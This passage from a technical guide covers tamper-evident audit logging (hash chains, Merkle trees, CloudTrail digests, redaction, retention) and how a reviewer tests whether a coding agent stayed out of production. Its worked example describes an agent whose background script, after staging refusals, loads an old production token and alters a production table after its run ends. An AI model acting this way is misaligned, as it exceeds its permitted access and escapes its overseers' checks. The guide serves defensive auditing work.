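| Condition | Question | Example of a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Action recoverability | What happened? | The log mentions a database call but not the query |
| Lifecycle coverage | In what context? | The log contains a successful call but not the blocked attempt before it |
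| Policy checkability | Did the call comply with the rules? | A rule requires approval, but the log has no field for approvals |
| Responsibility attribution | Who was responsible? | The log identifies a subagent but not the agent that started it |
| Evidence integrity | Can anyone trust the record? | Someone could change an entry without leaving a trace |

The paper also proves, for the third condition, that if a rule depends on a field that none of the relevant records contain, no number of those records is enough to determine whether a run followed the rule. It treats this as a separate outcome from compliance and violation, much like the verdict "undetermined". By the paper's own assessment, Aegis supports four of the conditions directly and responsibility attribution only partly, because it records the immediate caller but not the full delegation chain.

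The researchers ran their own code scanner on six open-source projects, including the coding agents OpenHands and SWE-agent, to show that current agents fall short. The scanner produced 617 security findings and rated 44% of them critical. Almost two thirds concerned tools that accept unchecked input from the model.

The 617 findings are a reason to inspect these projects, but they are not confirmed faults. The scanner looked for security weaknesses, not gaps in audit records, and the researchers argue only that software with such weaknesses is unlikely to produce trustworthy records. The scanner placed 134 of the findings in its highest confidence group. When the researchers ran a later version on OpenClaw, an open-source assistant, automatic sorting marked 615 of 680 findings as probable false alarms, mostly because OpenClaw deliberately gives its extensions wide access.

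### Reconstructing missing records

Nian and colleagues also tested a way to estimate which agent wrote each part of a combined text when logs are missing. Their method slightly changes how each agent chooses its words, following a pattern that someone with a secret key can later detect. In groups of four to six agents, it attributed 82% to 87% of tokens (words or pieces of words) correctly. In a harsher test that removed all agent identifiers, it scored only 21.5% to 24.5%, though the comparison methods scored at most 4.2%.

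The method could help establish which of several agents wrote a misleading report, if the team set it up before the run. It cannot show whether an agent queried a production database, because a database call doesn't leave the pattern in text that the method relies on. The researchers accept that it also cannot check rules or repair altered records. If a call is missing from the records, a reviewer has to look for its effects in the system that received it, as Wisp did when it examined the rebuilt tables.

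## Keeping the records intact, private and available

A team should first make sure nobody can remove the records it already has, because searching a database for side effects is a last resort. Wisp's investigators had to rely on a transcript that the agent could probably have edited. Dana's company can avoid this by sending its records to a third cloud account, separate from staging and production, where neither the agent nor Dana can write or delete anything.

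The restriction applies to Dana because her agent may work on her machine and with her authority. If she can delete logs, the agent may be able to as well. The restriction also protects her, since nobody can later suggest that she tidied up the evidence. The permissions might look like this:

| Who | Add records | Read records | Delete records | Change logging or retention settings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
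| migration-agent | No | No | No | No |
| Dana | No | Her own runs, without secrets | No | No |
| Collector | New records only | No | No | No |
| Reviewer | No | Yes | No | No |
| Log administrators | No | No | After the retention period | With a second person's approval |

The collector is a program that receives records from the harness and stores them. In many storage systems, permission to write a file includes permission to replace a file of the same name. The store must therefore refuse to replace existing files or keep every earlier version. An agent that stole the collector's credential could then add false records but not remove true ones. A provider can usually deliver its own logs straight to the audit account, without the collector.

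Append-only storage lets users add records but not change or delete them. Its value depends on who can turn the protection off. Amazon S3's version, Object Lock, has two modes. In governance mode, a user with a special permission can still delete a locked file. In compliance mode, nobody can delete it, not even the account's owner, until the retention date passes or somebody closes the account.

Compliance mode is safer for audit records, but it also locks in mistakes. If the harness writes a customer's passport number into a locked record, the company can't delete it until the retention period ends. Sensitive values therefore need to be dealt with before they reach the store.

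A lock on existing records also doesn't stop an administrator from switching off logging, so a change to the logging settings should require two people and alert somebody outside the team. NIST's catalogue includes optional extensions for storing records on a physically different system and for requiring two people to approve their deletion.

### Hash chains

Append-only storage prevents changes, provided that it works and its administrators are honest. A hash chain lets a reviewer detect a change if either assumption fails. Each record, r_i, gets a hash computed from the record itself and the previous hash:

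```text
h_i = H(h_{i-1} || r_i)
```

H is a hash function such as SHA-256, and || means joining two values end to end. The first record has no predecessor, so the chain begins with a fixed value, h_0. Suppose Dana's agent used the old production token and the log contains three records. The hashes below are invented and have four characters instead of SHA-256's 64.

| i | Record r_i | Calculation | h_i |
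|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | run-2291 opens `scripts/release.env` | H(0000 \|\| r_1) | 7c1e |
| 2 | run-2291 connects to production | H(7c1e \|\| r_2) | b209 |
| 3 | run-2291 reports that the migration runs | H(b209 \|\| r_3) | 4fd6 |

If an intruder changes "production" to "staging" in the second record, a reviewer who recalculates its hash gets e58a, which does not match the stored b209. If the intruder also replaces b209 with e58a, the third record fails the check, because H(e58a || r_3) is not the stored 4fd6.

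The intruder could also recalculate every later hash. Computing H requires no secret, so anyone can build a new, consistent chain. Deleting records from the end is even easier. If the intruder deletes the second and third records, the first still matches its hash, and the log appears to end after the agent opened a file.

A reviewer can detect both changes by comparing the log with a copy of the latest hash, 4fd6, kept where the intruder cannot reach it. The rewritten chain ends in a different value, and the shortened one ends in 7c1e. If the collector saves the latest hash there once a minute, an intruder could still remove up to a minute of records undetected.

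Schneier and Kelsey, in *Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines*, proposed a design in 1998 for machines that cannot contact a trusted computer that often. The machine starts with a secret key, A_0, which the trusted computer also knows. It uses the current key to authenticate each link of the chain, replaces the key with its hash, and erases the old one:

```text
Z_j     = MAC(A_j, Y_j)
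A_{j+1} = H(A_j)
```

Y_j is the chain's current hash, and MAC is a function that produces a tag only someone with the key can compute. An intruder who takes over after record 50 finds A_51 but cannot compute A_50 from it, so they cannot forge a replacement for any earlier record. The trusted computer can recompute every key from A_0 and check the whole log. The design also writes a closing record, so a log without one has either lost its last entries or was never closed properly.

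Schneier and Kelsey acknowledged that an intruder who takes over a machine controls what it records from then on. They also said that no cryptographic method can prevent records from being deleted, and that preventing deletion takes write-once hardware such as a recordable CD or a paper printout. A machine with a reliable connection, they noted, can send each record to the trusted computer as it is created. Most coding agents need a connection to reach their model anyway, so keeping their records in a separate account provides most of the protection, and a chain is an additional check.

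### Merkle trees

To check one old record against the latest hash in a chain, a reviewer needs every record after it. A Merkle tree, named after the cryptographer Ralph Merkle, makes the check much shorter by hashing records in pairs. With four records, the calculation is:

```text
a = H(r_1)        b = H(r_2)        c = H(r_3)        d = H(r_4)
left = H(a || b)                    right = H(c || d)
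root = H(left || right)
```

The root depends on all four records. To prove that r_3 is in the log, the log's operator supplies r_3 and two hashes, d and left. The reviewer calculates c from r_3, then right from c and d, and then the root from left and right. If the result matches a root that the reviewer already trusts, r_3 was in the log when the operator computed that root.

Doubling the number of records adds one level to the tree and one hash to the proof. A proof for one record in a log of 1,048,576 (2^20) needs 20 hashes, or 640 bytes at 32 bytes each. The proof contains none of the other records, so a company can show an outside investigator one call without disclosing the rest.

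*Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging* (Crosby and Wallach, 2009) adapted the hash tree to logs that keep growing. Crosby and Wallach estimated that a hash chain might need 800 MB to prove that one event belonged to a log of 80 million, while their prototype needed 3 KB. The prototype processed 1,750 events a second on one processor core. Elastic collected 13 million events from its developers in two months, an average of only about 2.5 a second, so speed is no reason for a company to leave its records unprotected.

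Their design can also prove that a log has only grown. Suppose the reviewer kept the root from yesterday, when the log contained r_1 and r_2. That root is the value called left above. The operator supplies right, and the reviewer checks that H(left || right) equals today's root. If it does, nobody has changed or removed yesterday's records.

This protection works only if somebody performs the checks. Crosby and Wallach assume that the log's operator may be dishonest and show different versions of the log to different people, so auditors need to compare the roots they receive. If the operator knows nobody will check a particular root, it can alter the records behind that root undetected. A company should schedule these checks instead of waiting for an incident.

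The best-known public use of the method is Certificate Transparency, a system of logs for the certificates that browsers use to verify websites. Anyone can monitor the logs for wrongly issued certificates. According to the IETF's *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0*, a person who holds a log's signed timestamp can later demand proof that the log includes the certificate, and failure to provide it is evidence that the log is not operating correctly.

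Because a company's audit log is private, the company has to decide who outside should hold the log's roots. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) points out that outsiders still have to trust the operator if an append-only log stays inside the operator's own domain. It proposes anchoring hashes in a blockchain, but mentions timestamping services and transparency logs as alternatives. For an internal review of Dana's run, a hash in an account controlled by another team would probably be enough. If a customer disputes the company's account of an incident, a copy held by an outside auditor would be more convincing.

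### CloudTrail's signed digests

CloudTrail, AWS's audit log, for example, delivers a digest file every hour that lists the log files from that hour with a SHA-256 hash of each. According to AWS's *CloudTrail digest file structure*, each digest also contains the hash and signature of the previous one, so the digests form a chain. AWS signs each digest with a private key that its customers do not have, so even an administrator with full control of the accounts at Dana's company could not forge a digest to match an altered log.

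AWS delivers a digest every hour, even when there is no activity, so an intruder who deletes the latest digests leaves a detectable gap. The regular digests also act as a heartbeat, a signal sent at fixed intervals to show that the recorder is still working.

Turning the feature off breaks the chain. In AWS's example, a customer disables it at noon on 2 January and enables it again at noon on 10 January, and AWS never creates digests for the log files delivered in between. The first digest after a restart has empty fields for the previous hash and signature. A reviewer who finds such a digest in the middle of an investigation period should ask who restarted the feature and why. An apparent break can also have a harmless cause, because AWS may redeliver delayed digests out of order after an outage or a mistake in the storage settings.

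AWS's *Enabling log file integrity validation for CloudTrail* says that the feature is on by default for new trails created in the web console. A team that creates trails from the command line has to request it. The customer also has to check the digests, either by running a validation command or by building a tool, according to AWS's *Validating CloudTrail log file integrity*. CloudTrail stores the digests in a separate folder of the same bucket as the logs, so that bucket belongs in the audit account.

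Nian and colleagues rank the protection of records on a four-step scale: none, append-only, hash-chained and signed. CloudTrail with validation would reach the top step. The scale is a fair way to compare formats, but it doesn't account for where the records and keys are kept. If the agent can read the signing key, a signed log on the agent's machine is weaker evidence than an append-only store in a separate account.

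### Calls that nobody recorded

These methods protect records once they are written, but none can show that a call was never recorded. Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, proves this by comparing two possible histories. In the first, Dana's agent makes two permitted calls, and the harness records both. In the second, the agent makes the same two calls and a third to production, which the harness doesn't record. The records, hashes and signatures are identical, so any rule that uses only this evidence must give the same verdict for both histories. The only safe verdict is "undetermined", because "held" would be wrong for the second history and "crossed" would be wrong for the first.

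Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Hearsay*, demonstrated the problem with aider, an open-source coding harness. They added a hash chain to aider's records and made aider write false records as it ran. The chain verified in all 28 runs, although aider had left out one of the model's replies in 14 of them and added a sentence the model had never written in the other 14.

They also found that SWE-agent, a harness that accepts one tool call at a time, lost records of calls without any interference. When a model sent several calls in one reply, the harness rejected them and saved neither the reply nor the rejection. In 19 of 28 runs with one model, records were incomplete for this reason or because a call had an invalid argument. The harness did not run the rejected calls, so this fault would hide attempts to cross into production but not successful crossings. An attempt can be the first sign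 that an agent is looking for a way in.

Careful reading misses many altered records. Dai and colleagues altered one detail in each of 115 records. A three-person panel, deciding by majority, identified 37% of the altered copies and wrongly flagged 10% of the clean ones. One of the models tested identified 49% and wrongly flagged 5%. The researchers deliberately made the changes hard to spot, so clumsy tampering would probably be easier to notice. Comparing the records with a log kept outside the harness worked far better. In one set of tests, it exposed 64 of 66 alterations and flagged none of the 84 clean records.

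*Agent Flight Recorder* (2026), which describes a tamper-evident recorder for agents, lists completeness as a "non-goal". The recorder protects the events that reach it but does not guarantee that all events do. A buyer who hears that a product's logs are "complete and tamper-proof" should ask which outside record shows that they are complete.

Sequence numbers and heartbeats help detect missing records and recorder failures. If the store receives records 111 and 113 from run-2291 but not 112, record 112 is missing. If the run's last heartbeat gave a count of 113 written records and the store holds only the first 111, the last two are missing. If the heartbeats stop while the sandbox is still sending network traffic, the recorder has probably failed.

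These checks find records that went missing after the harness numbered them. A call that a script makes on its own never gets a number, so it leaves no gap. A recorder could also stop for ten seconds between one-minute heartbeats without being noticed, which is long enough to miss a deletion like the one at PocketOS.

### Secrets and personal data

A detailed audit trail can contain passwords from commands, customer records from query results and private messages from prompts. If an agent reads customer data in production and the harness saves the output, the log now holds another copy of that data. People who have no access to the production database may be able to read it there.

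The harness should remove secrets before it writes a record, because removing them afterwards would break the hashes and a locked store would not allow it. Automatic filters recognise secrets by their format or field name, so they can miss a password in the middle of a script. They can also remove too much. If a filter replaced every long string of letters and digits with "[removed]", it would remove the volume identifier from a request like PocketOS's, and the record would no longer show which volume the agent deleted.

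A keyed hash allows reviewers to match values without seeing them. The harness, or a separate service, combines the value with a secret key and stores the result:

```text
tag = HMAC(k, value)
```

HMAC is a standard way to compute such a tag. The same value and key always give the same tag, so the company can compute tags for its known production credentials and search the records for them. If the tag of release-bot's token appears in a command from run-2291, the agent put the token in that command. A person who can read only the log cannot recover the token.

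An ordinary hash is less safe than a keyed hash for values that people can guess. There are only ten billion possible ten-digit phone numbers, and a modern graphics card can hash them all in well under a minute. With a keyed hash, an attacker who lacks the key cannot test guesses this way. The company must therefore store the key apart from the log and out of the agent's reach. It must also keep the key as long as the records, because it cannot compute matching tags for old records without the key.

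Every method gives up some evidence:

| Treatment | What a reviewer can still establish | What the reviewer loses |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the value | That the call contained something sensitive | Which credential or customer it involved |
| Replace it with a label, such as "production password" | The type of value | Whether two calls used the same password |
| Store a keyed hash | Whether two values are identical | The value itself, and any near match, such as a token with an extra character |
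| Store only the size and a keyed hash of the output | Roughly how much the agent read, and whether a saved copy matches | What the agent read |
| Encrypt the full content and restrict the key | Everything, after approval | Time, and the content itself if somebody loses the key |

For most calls, the company can keep a readable record of the operation, resource and outcome, with keyed hashes in place of credentials. It can encrypt full arguments and outputs separately and open them only for an investigation. In the example of the 4,000 rows, the readable record would show the crossing. To know which customers to notify, the company would also need the encrypted output, or at least keyed hashes of the customer numbers.

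Schneier and Kelsey designed their log to allow such partial access. Each record's encryption key depends on the record's type, so the trusted computer can, for example, give a reviewer the keys for network records while withholding those for prompts. Because the hash chain covers the encrypted text, the reviewer can check that the whole log is intact without reading all of it. A company should also record who opens the encrypted content, since that access can be a breach of privacy.

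Privacy rules may require data to be deleted before the audit trail expires. *aiAuthZ* (Kodathala, 2026) describes a gateway that can erase content and keep the trail verifiable. It encrypts message content, arguments and results, but its hash chain covers only each row's decision and a digest of the content. When the retention period for content ends, the gateway erases the encrypted data, keeps the row, and adds a record of the erasure to the chain. A reviewer can still verify the chain and see that the gateway allowed a call, but can no longer read the arguments. The remaining digests should be keyed, because otherwise somebody could use them to confirm a guess about the erased text.

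### Legal and contractual duties

The Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard (PCI DSS) requires companies that handle card payments to keep audit logs for at least twelve months, with the latest three months immediately available for analysis. Card companies enforce the standard through contracts. It covers systems that store, process or transmit card data, or that could affect the security of that data, so it would apply to calls by Dana's agent that reached such a system. It would not necessarily apply to a staging environment with invented data and no connection to the production environment.

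Article 12 of the European Union's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. As adopted in 2024, the Act also requires providers and users of these systems to keep the logs they control for at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise. The EU has since postponed these duties. Zhao gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III, such as recruitment and credit scoring, and 2 August 2028 for AI in the regulated products listed in Annex I, such as medical devices.

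Most coding agents fall outside these duties, because classification depends on a system's purpose, and writing and repairing software is not in itself a high-risk use. A company that used an agent's records to evaluate its developers' performance might bring the evaluation system within the Act, since Annex III covers monitoring workers. For an agent like Dana's, the company has to set its own standard. Even complying with Article 12 would not be enough for a boundary review, because the article does not specify which records would settle a particular claim, as Zhao observes.

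### How long to keep the records

Records kept only for the legal minimum period may be gone by the time a reviewer needs them. People notice a deleted production database within minutes, but they might not notice a copied customer table until the data turns up somewhere else. Ojewale and colleagues give two hypothetical investigations, both into problems that surface months after a system's release. In a real case with a delay at least as long, an AI laboratory discovered in August 2026 an incident that had occurred in January. Any retention period of six months or less would have been too short for that incident.

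The general rule follows from the order of events. A reviewer can use a record only if it still exists when somebody discovers the problem. Retention must therefore exceed the longest plausible delay in discovery. It also has to cover the events that led up to the crossing and the time the company needs to suspend automatic deletion:

```text
retention > longest discovery delay + earlier history needed + time to stop deletion
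```

If Dana's company checks for use of old credentials only once a year, and an agent uses release-bot's token to access production the day after a check, the company might not notice for 365 days. A reviewer may also need the previous 30 days of records to reconstruct how the agent found the token, and the company may take up to 14 days to stop deletion, so records must last more than 409 days. Keeping them for only twelve months would lose the records that show how the agent found the token. Checking every three months would cut the requirement to about 135 days, though incidents that come to light more slowly, such as through a customer complaint, could still justify keeping records longer.

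The source with the shortest retention period limits how far back a complete investigation can go. If the provider keeps its log for 18 months but the harness deletes transcripts after 30 days, a reviewer in month six can see what happened in production but not what the agent was trying to do. All the records should be kept for the same period, along with everything needed to interpret them, including old versions of the inventory, the list of which run received which token, and the keys for encrypted content.

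Storage cost is rarely a good reason to delete the structured records early. At the average of 524 bytes that Shah and Kathrotia measured, a year of events at Elastic's rate would take up about 41 GB. Full transcripts and outputs are much larger and more sensitive, so a company may reasonably delete them sooner. Once they are deleted, a reviewer could still show that a run had read from production but might not be able to tell what it had read.

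Finally, the company should practise retrieving old records. Retrieving and decrypting the records of a year-old run would reveal any missing logs or lost keys before an investigation needs them. Zhao gives an example where a storage migration destroys an hour of authorization records, making one email impossible to judge. Zhao recommends reporting such a loss as a record-keeping failure, separately from the verdict on the agent.

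## How a reviewer checks that the boundary held

Suppose that a colleague from another team reviews the runs of Dana's agent for the seven days from Wednesday 30 September to Tuesday 6 October 2026. The review has eight steps:

1. Write the boundary as a statement that the records can prove or disprove.
2. List every run in the period.
3. Confirm that every log source was working.
4. Label the destination of each call.
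5. Reconcile the sources, which means matching records of the same calls from independent logs and explaining every record left over.
6. Trace each production change back to a principal with the authority to make it.
7. Examine the refused attempts.
8. Give one of the three verdicts: held, crossed or undetermined.

### A boundary that the records can test

The company's rule is that a run may read and change staging but may not read or change production. To test it, the reviewer also needs to know which programs count as part of a run, which list defines production, and which period the review covers. A testable version might read:

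> Between 00:00 UTC on 30 September and 00:00 UTC on 7 October 2026, migration-agent runs and the processes they started did not read or change any resource that the inventory listed as production at the time, whatever credential they used. This excludes changes that a person approved and the release pipeline deployed.

Each part of the statement determines which records the reviewer needs. "No process that such a run started" requires process records from the sandbox. "Whatever credential it used" means that searching for the agent's own role is not enough. "Read" requires data-access logs, which most providers leave off by default. If the company never turned them on for production, the reviewer should split the statement into one about changes and one about reads, judge the first, and report the second as undetermined.

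The reviewer must check each run against the rule that applied when it took place. If somebody tightened the rule on Monday, a call from the previous Friday that the old rule allowed is not a boundary crossing.

### Every run and every call

The harness lists 38 runs for the week. The reviewer compares this list with a source that the harness does not control, the record of staging credentials that the company issued:

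```sql
SELECT c.run, c.credential, c.issued_at
FROM credentials_issued c
LEFT JOIN harness_runs r ON r.run = c.run
WHERE r.run IS NULL
  AND c.issued_at >= '2026-09-30' AND c.issued_at < '2026-10-07';
```

The query returns two more runs, so the correct total is 40. Both started on a schedule at night, and the harness keeps its records of scheduled runs in a different folder.

Gruber and Hilgert (2026), in *Foundations for Investigations of Agentic AI Systems*, studied the assistant OpenClaw by saving an image of the disk after each action and comparing consecutive images. They found conversations and tool calls in one set of files, execution logs of scheduled tasks in another, and subagent tracking in a third. OpenClaw also uses "run" to mean a single interaction within a session that may last much longer, so two reviewers could report different totals for the same week unless they agree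 on what to count.

The list needs an entry for each call as well as each run. According to *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* (2026), a survey of logging methods, records of runs or of messages between agents are not records of individual calls. *Do Tool Calls Execute as Intended?* (2026) reports that a resumed conversation copies its earlier calls into the new transcript, so a reviewer has to remove the copies before counting calls.

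### Evidence that the logs were on

The reviewer now needs positive evidence that each source was recording throughout the week:

| Source | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Harness | No missing sequence numbers, a heartbeat every minute, and a start and end record for each run |
| Sandbox process and network logs | Heartbeats from each sandbox until the company deleted it |
| Provider logs for staging and production | 168 hourly digests from each account, and no change to the logging settings |
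| Database logs for staging and production | An entry every ten minutes from a test query that a separate program sends |

If a log has no entry for some stage of a run, the stage may never have happened, or nobody may have recorded it. Nian and colleagues leave this problem open, and start and end records help with it. For provider logs, AWS notes that the digest for an hour without activity lets a customer assert that no log files were delivered in that hour. If the digest is missing, the customer can't assert anything about the hour.

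A query can search for gaps by listing every hour in which a source should have shown a sign of life but didn't:

```sql
SELECT s.source, h.hour
FROM expected_sources s
CROSS JOIN hours_in_period h
LEFT JOIN signs_of_life l
  ON l.source = s.source AND l.hour = h.hour
WHERE l.source IS NULL;
```

The query returns nothing for Dana's week, but it can't detect a gap in a log missing from the list of expected sources. It would also miss an outage of a few minutes, which the reviewer has to look for in the shorter heartbeats.

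### Collecting and labelling the calls

In this example, the harness lists every outbound call that a program, including a script, makes or attempts while one of the agent's tool calls is open. It stops recording when the tool call returns. The list for the week contains 12,000 outbound calls.

The reviewer then collects the outside records. The network log and the provider log may both describe one call, so the reviewer first merges such entries into a single event. This query selects the relevant ones:

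```sql
SELECT *
FROM outside_events
WHERE time >= '2026-09-30' AND time < '2026-10-07'
  AND (credential IN (SELECT credential FROM run_credentials)
       OR source_address IN (SELECT address FROM sandbox_addresses));
```

A real query would also check which sandbox held each address at the time. The `OR` is essential because the first condition alone would omit every call that an agent made with somebody else's credential.

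The result is 12,004 events. The reviewer applies the labelling rule to each one, using the inventory and the boundary, and gets "forbidden" for three. Two are tests the company arranged. The third is a change to the production table `reservations` on Friday 2 October, made with release-bot's credential.

### Reconciling the two lists

The label only identifies a forbidden change. To find out how it happened and whether the logs are missing others like it, the reviewer matches the harness's calls with the outside events.

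A shared request identifier gives the most reliable match. Without one, the reviewer can match on the run, the destination, the operation and the time, within the clock difference that the company accepts. Command text is a poor basis for matching because it can change after the harness records it and before it runs. *Do Tool Calls Execute as Intended?* treats a Bash command as exposed to such changes if it contains an embedded block of text or a pair of backslashes, or is at least 1,000 characters long. No other Bash command changed when the researchers replayed recorded calls.

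The reviewer may match each record only once. Otherwise, one approved deletion in the harness's list could account for two deletions in the provider's log, and the reviewer would miss the second. An automatic retry can legitimately produce two events from one call, but the reviewer should record the retry as the explanation for the extra event instead of changing the matching rule to allow it.

Two queries then find the leftovers on each side:

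```sql
-- Calls in the harness's list with no outside event
SELECT h.*
FROM harness_calls h
LEFT JOIN matches m ON m.call_id = h.call_id
WHERE m.call_id IS NULL;

-- Outside events with no call in the harness's list
SELECT e.*
FROM selected_events e
LEFT JOIN matches m ON m.event_id = e.event_id
WHERE m.event_id IS NULL;
```

| | Harness's list | Outside logs |
|---|---|---|
| Total | 12,000 | 12,004 |
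| Matched | 11,990 | 11,990 |
| Left over | 10 | 14 |

Twenty-four records have no match in the other list, although the totals differ by only four. Totals can be equal even when both lists are missing records, so the reviewer should never rely on totals alone.

The ten leftover harness entries record calls that never left the machine. Six went to a test database inside the sandbox, and the harness refused the other four before sending them. The reviewer confirms this in the sandbox's network log, which contains no connections for those calls. If they had been successful calls to a cloud account, their absence from that account's log would have meant the log was losing entries, and the reviewer would have had to return to the previous step.

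Of the 14 leftover outside events, 11 are token renewals. A helper program in the sandbox requests them on its own schedule, outside any tool call, so the harness does not list them. The reviewer still checks the authorization server's log to confirm that each renewal was for the same run and granted no extra permissions.

The other three events came from sandbox-09:

| Time on 2 October (UTC) | Source | Entry |
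|---|---|---|
| 17:42:10 | Harness | Tool call 64 of run-2247 starts `./retry_repair.sh` and returns at once with exit code 0 |
| 17:42:11 | Staging database | Refuses an expired staging token |
| 17:44:30 | Harness | run-2247 ends |
| 17:47:11 | Staging database | Refuses the same token again |
| 17:52:12 | Production database | release-bot alters the table `reservations` |

The agent had written this script to keep trying a repair until it worked:

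```bash
#!/bin/bash
until psql "$DATABASE_URL" -f repair_0039.sql; do
  sleep 300
  attempts=$((attempts + 1))
  [ "$attempts" -ge 2 ] && source scripts/release.env
done &
```

The `&` at the end ran the loop in the background, so the tool call returned before the loop had done anything. The staging token in `DATABASE_URL` had expired, so the first two connection attempts failed. The script then loaded `release.env`, which replaced the staging address and token with the old production ones, and the third attempt succeeded. The sandbox's process log shows that all three attempts came from the loop that tool call 64 started.

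A reviewer who read only the harness log would have concluded that the boundary held that week. The log records 12,000 outbound calls, none of which changed production, and a script that apparently finished without an error. Production changed almost eight minutes after the run ended, so a boundary that covered only calls "during a run" would not have covered the change. The testable statement covers it because it includes any process that a run started.

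### Why the search must run both ways

The reviewer found this script partly by luck, since its calls came from a sandbox address. If the agent had instead put the old token into the settings of a test job on the company's build server, the production log would have contained release-bot's name and the build server's address. Neither matches the query that collected the 12,004 events, so the reconciliation would have balanced even though the crossing was missing from it.

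A search that starts from the agent's calls can find only those that the reviewer knows how to connect to an agent. If the agent finds a credential, it may break that connection. The reviewer therefore also starts from production, takes every change in the period regardless of who made it, and asks who authorised it:

```sql
SELECT e.time, e.credential, e.source_address, e.resource, e.operation
FROM production_events e
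LEFT JOIN authorised_changes a
  ON a.event_id = e.event_id
 AND a.approved_at <= e.time
WHERE e.time >= '2026-09-30' AND e.time < '2026-10-07'
  AND e.kind = 'change'
  AND e.outcome = 'success'
  AND a.event_id IS NULL;
```

The query doesn't filter on agents, sandboxes or their credentials. The release pipeline made 209 of that week's 212 production changes in deployments that people had approved, and an on-call engineer made two under a ticket. The query returns the remaining one, release-bot's change to `reservations`. It would have returned the same change if the script had run on the build server.

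The table of authorised changes has to link each approval to a specific change. If it only listed release-bot as an approved account, the query would return nothing. On a day with a real release, an agent's use of the old token could also look like legitimate work, so the reviewer should match each change to a deployment number and check that the call came from the pipeline's own machines.

Production reads are usually too numerous to check one by one. The reviewer can group them by credential and source address, set aside the combinations that belong to the company's own applications, and examine the rest. A database administrator's account reading a table from a sandbox address would stand out even if it did so only once.

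Wisp's investigators also worked backwards, from the rebuilt tables to the command that emptied them. *LEDGER* (Kim, Miao and Liu, 2026) describes a tool for working this way. It arranges the records of an agent's session as a graph, so that a reviewer can start from a claim or a changed file and follow links to the actions and checks behind it. This could save the reviewer a lot of reading once a run is under suspicion. But the tool builds its graph from the session's own transcript and hooks, and its developers warn that hooks may not capture every tool call. If a script changed production after the session ended, the reviewer would have no starting point in the graph for tracing that change.

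A reviewer who starts from the production log can also miss calls to systems outside the company. If an agent uploads a customer table to a public website, the log may contain the read but not the upload. If it changes another company's system, the log contains nothing. The reviewer can find these calls only by starting from the agent and following each call outwards.

### Refused attempts

The records contain eight refusals for the week. The harness refused four calls, the staging database refused the script twice, and the production account refused the company's two tests.

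Nian and colleagues show why a reviewer should read refusals together with what came next. In their example, a policy check blocks an agent's email, and the agent tries again with different content and gets a person's approval. A log that contains only the second email looks like ordinary approved work. If the log also includes the refusal, the reviewer can ask whether the agent corrected a mistake or reworded the message to get past the check, and whether the approver knew about the first attempt.

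For environment boundaries, the pattern to look for is a refusal followed by a success with a different credential:

```sql
SELECT r.time AS refused_at, s.time AS succeeded_at,
       r.credential AS first_credential,
       s.credential AS second_credential, s.resource
FROM selected_events r
JOIN selected_events s
  ON s.sandbox = r.sandbox
 AND s.time > r.time
 AND s.time <= r.time + INTERVAL '15 minutes'
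 AND s.credential <> r.credential
WHERE r.outcome = 'refused' AND s.outcome = 'success';
```

This query returns release-bot's change twice, once for each of the staging refusals before it. It also returns harmless pairs, such as a call that failed because its token had expired and then succeeded after a renewal, so the reviewer has to check whether the second credential belonged to the same run. An alert based on this query would have fired too late to prevent the change. An alert on the first refusal would have left someone ten minutes to stop the script, but expired tokens are common, so most such alerts would be false alarms.

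### The verdict

The reviewer gives a verdict for each run and then one for the week. A successful forbidden call makes the verdict "crossed" even if some logs are incomplete, because the production database's record of the change is enough to prove it. To give a verdict of "held", the reviewer needs a working source for every route in the boundary statement, a label for every destination and an explanation for every leftover record. If any of these is missing and no crossing is proven, the verdict is "undetermined".

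In this example, run-2247 crossed the boundary, so the verdict for the whole week is "crossed". The other 39 runs get the verdict "held" if they pass the same check. If the production database log had stopped for six hours on Thursday, the verdict for the runs active during those hours would be "undetermined", but run-2247 would still be "crossed" because it crossed on Friday.

Whether the agent wrote the fallback to `release.env` deliberately or carelessly, the company should revoke the token, find out what the change did to the reservations, and stop background processes when a run ends.

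### What a random sample can and cannot show

The company might prefer to save time by having someone read 300 of the 12,000 harness records, chosen at random. Suppose none of the 300 contains a crossing. If a share *p* of all records were crossings, each randomly chosen record would be clean with probability 1 − *p*, and all 300 would be clean with probability (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which a clean sample would still turn up 5% of the time:

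```text
(1 - p)^300 = 0.05
p = 1 - 0.05^(1/300) = 0.0099, or about 1%
```

*Estimating the chances of something that hasn't happened yet* (Cook, 2010) gives a shortcut. If an event hasn't occurred in *n* observations, its probability is probably below 3/*n*. The 3 is there because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3. For 300 records, the shortcut also gives an upper limit of 1%.

One per cent of 12,000 is 120. A clean sample is therefore consistent with as many as 120 forbidden calls, when one can be enough to delete a database. The chance of finding at least one crossing depends heavily on how many there are:

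| Crossings among 12,000 records | Chance that a sample of 300 includes at least one |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2.5% |
| 10 | 22% |
| 50 | 72% |
| 120 | 95% |

If only one record contains a crossing, the reviewer would have to read 95% of the records, or 11,400, to have a 95% chance of including it, so it makes more sense to have a program compare all of them.

Sampling whole runs instead of individual records makes the bound weaker. A reviewer who reads ten of the 40 runs in full may have read 3,000 records, but the sample size for estimating how many runs crossed the boundary is still ten. Ten clean runs would be consistent with crossings in as many as nine of the 40.

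A reviewer who samples records can draw conclusions only about the list they came from. In Dana's week, even reading all 12,000 harness records would not have revealed the change to production, because it was not among them.

Sampling is still useful for estimating common faults. A reviewer could check 300 of the 11,990 matches by hand to see whether the matching program pairs the right records, or inspect 300 records to see how often the destination field is empty. If 30 of those have no destination, the reviewer can conclude that the problem is widespread without reading the rest. Sampling is also a reasonable way to check routine permitted calls after the reviewer has examined all production events, refusals and leftover records.

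### Positive controls

If a search finds no boundary crossing, there may have been none, or the company may have been unable to detect one. Laboratories deal with the same problem by running a positive control, which is a sample known to contain the substance they are testing for. If the control comes back negative, the test is faulty.

For an environment boundary, the control is a harmless call that the rules forbid. Dana's company creates an empty production table called `boundary_check`. A test run in an ordinary sandbox then tries to read the table with a staging credential. If the barrier fails, the call returns no data and changes nothing. The company checks three things:

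| Question | Expected result | What a failure means |
|---|---|---|
| Did the barrier refuse the call? | The production account denies the read | An agent could have used the same route |
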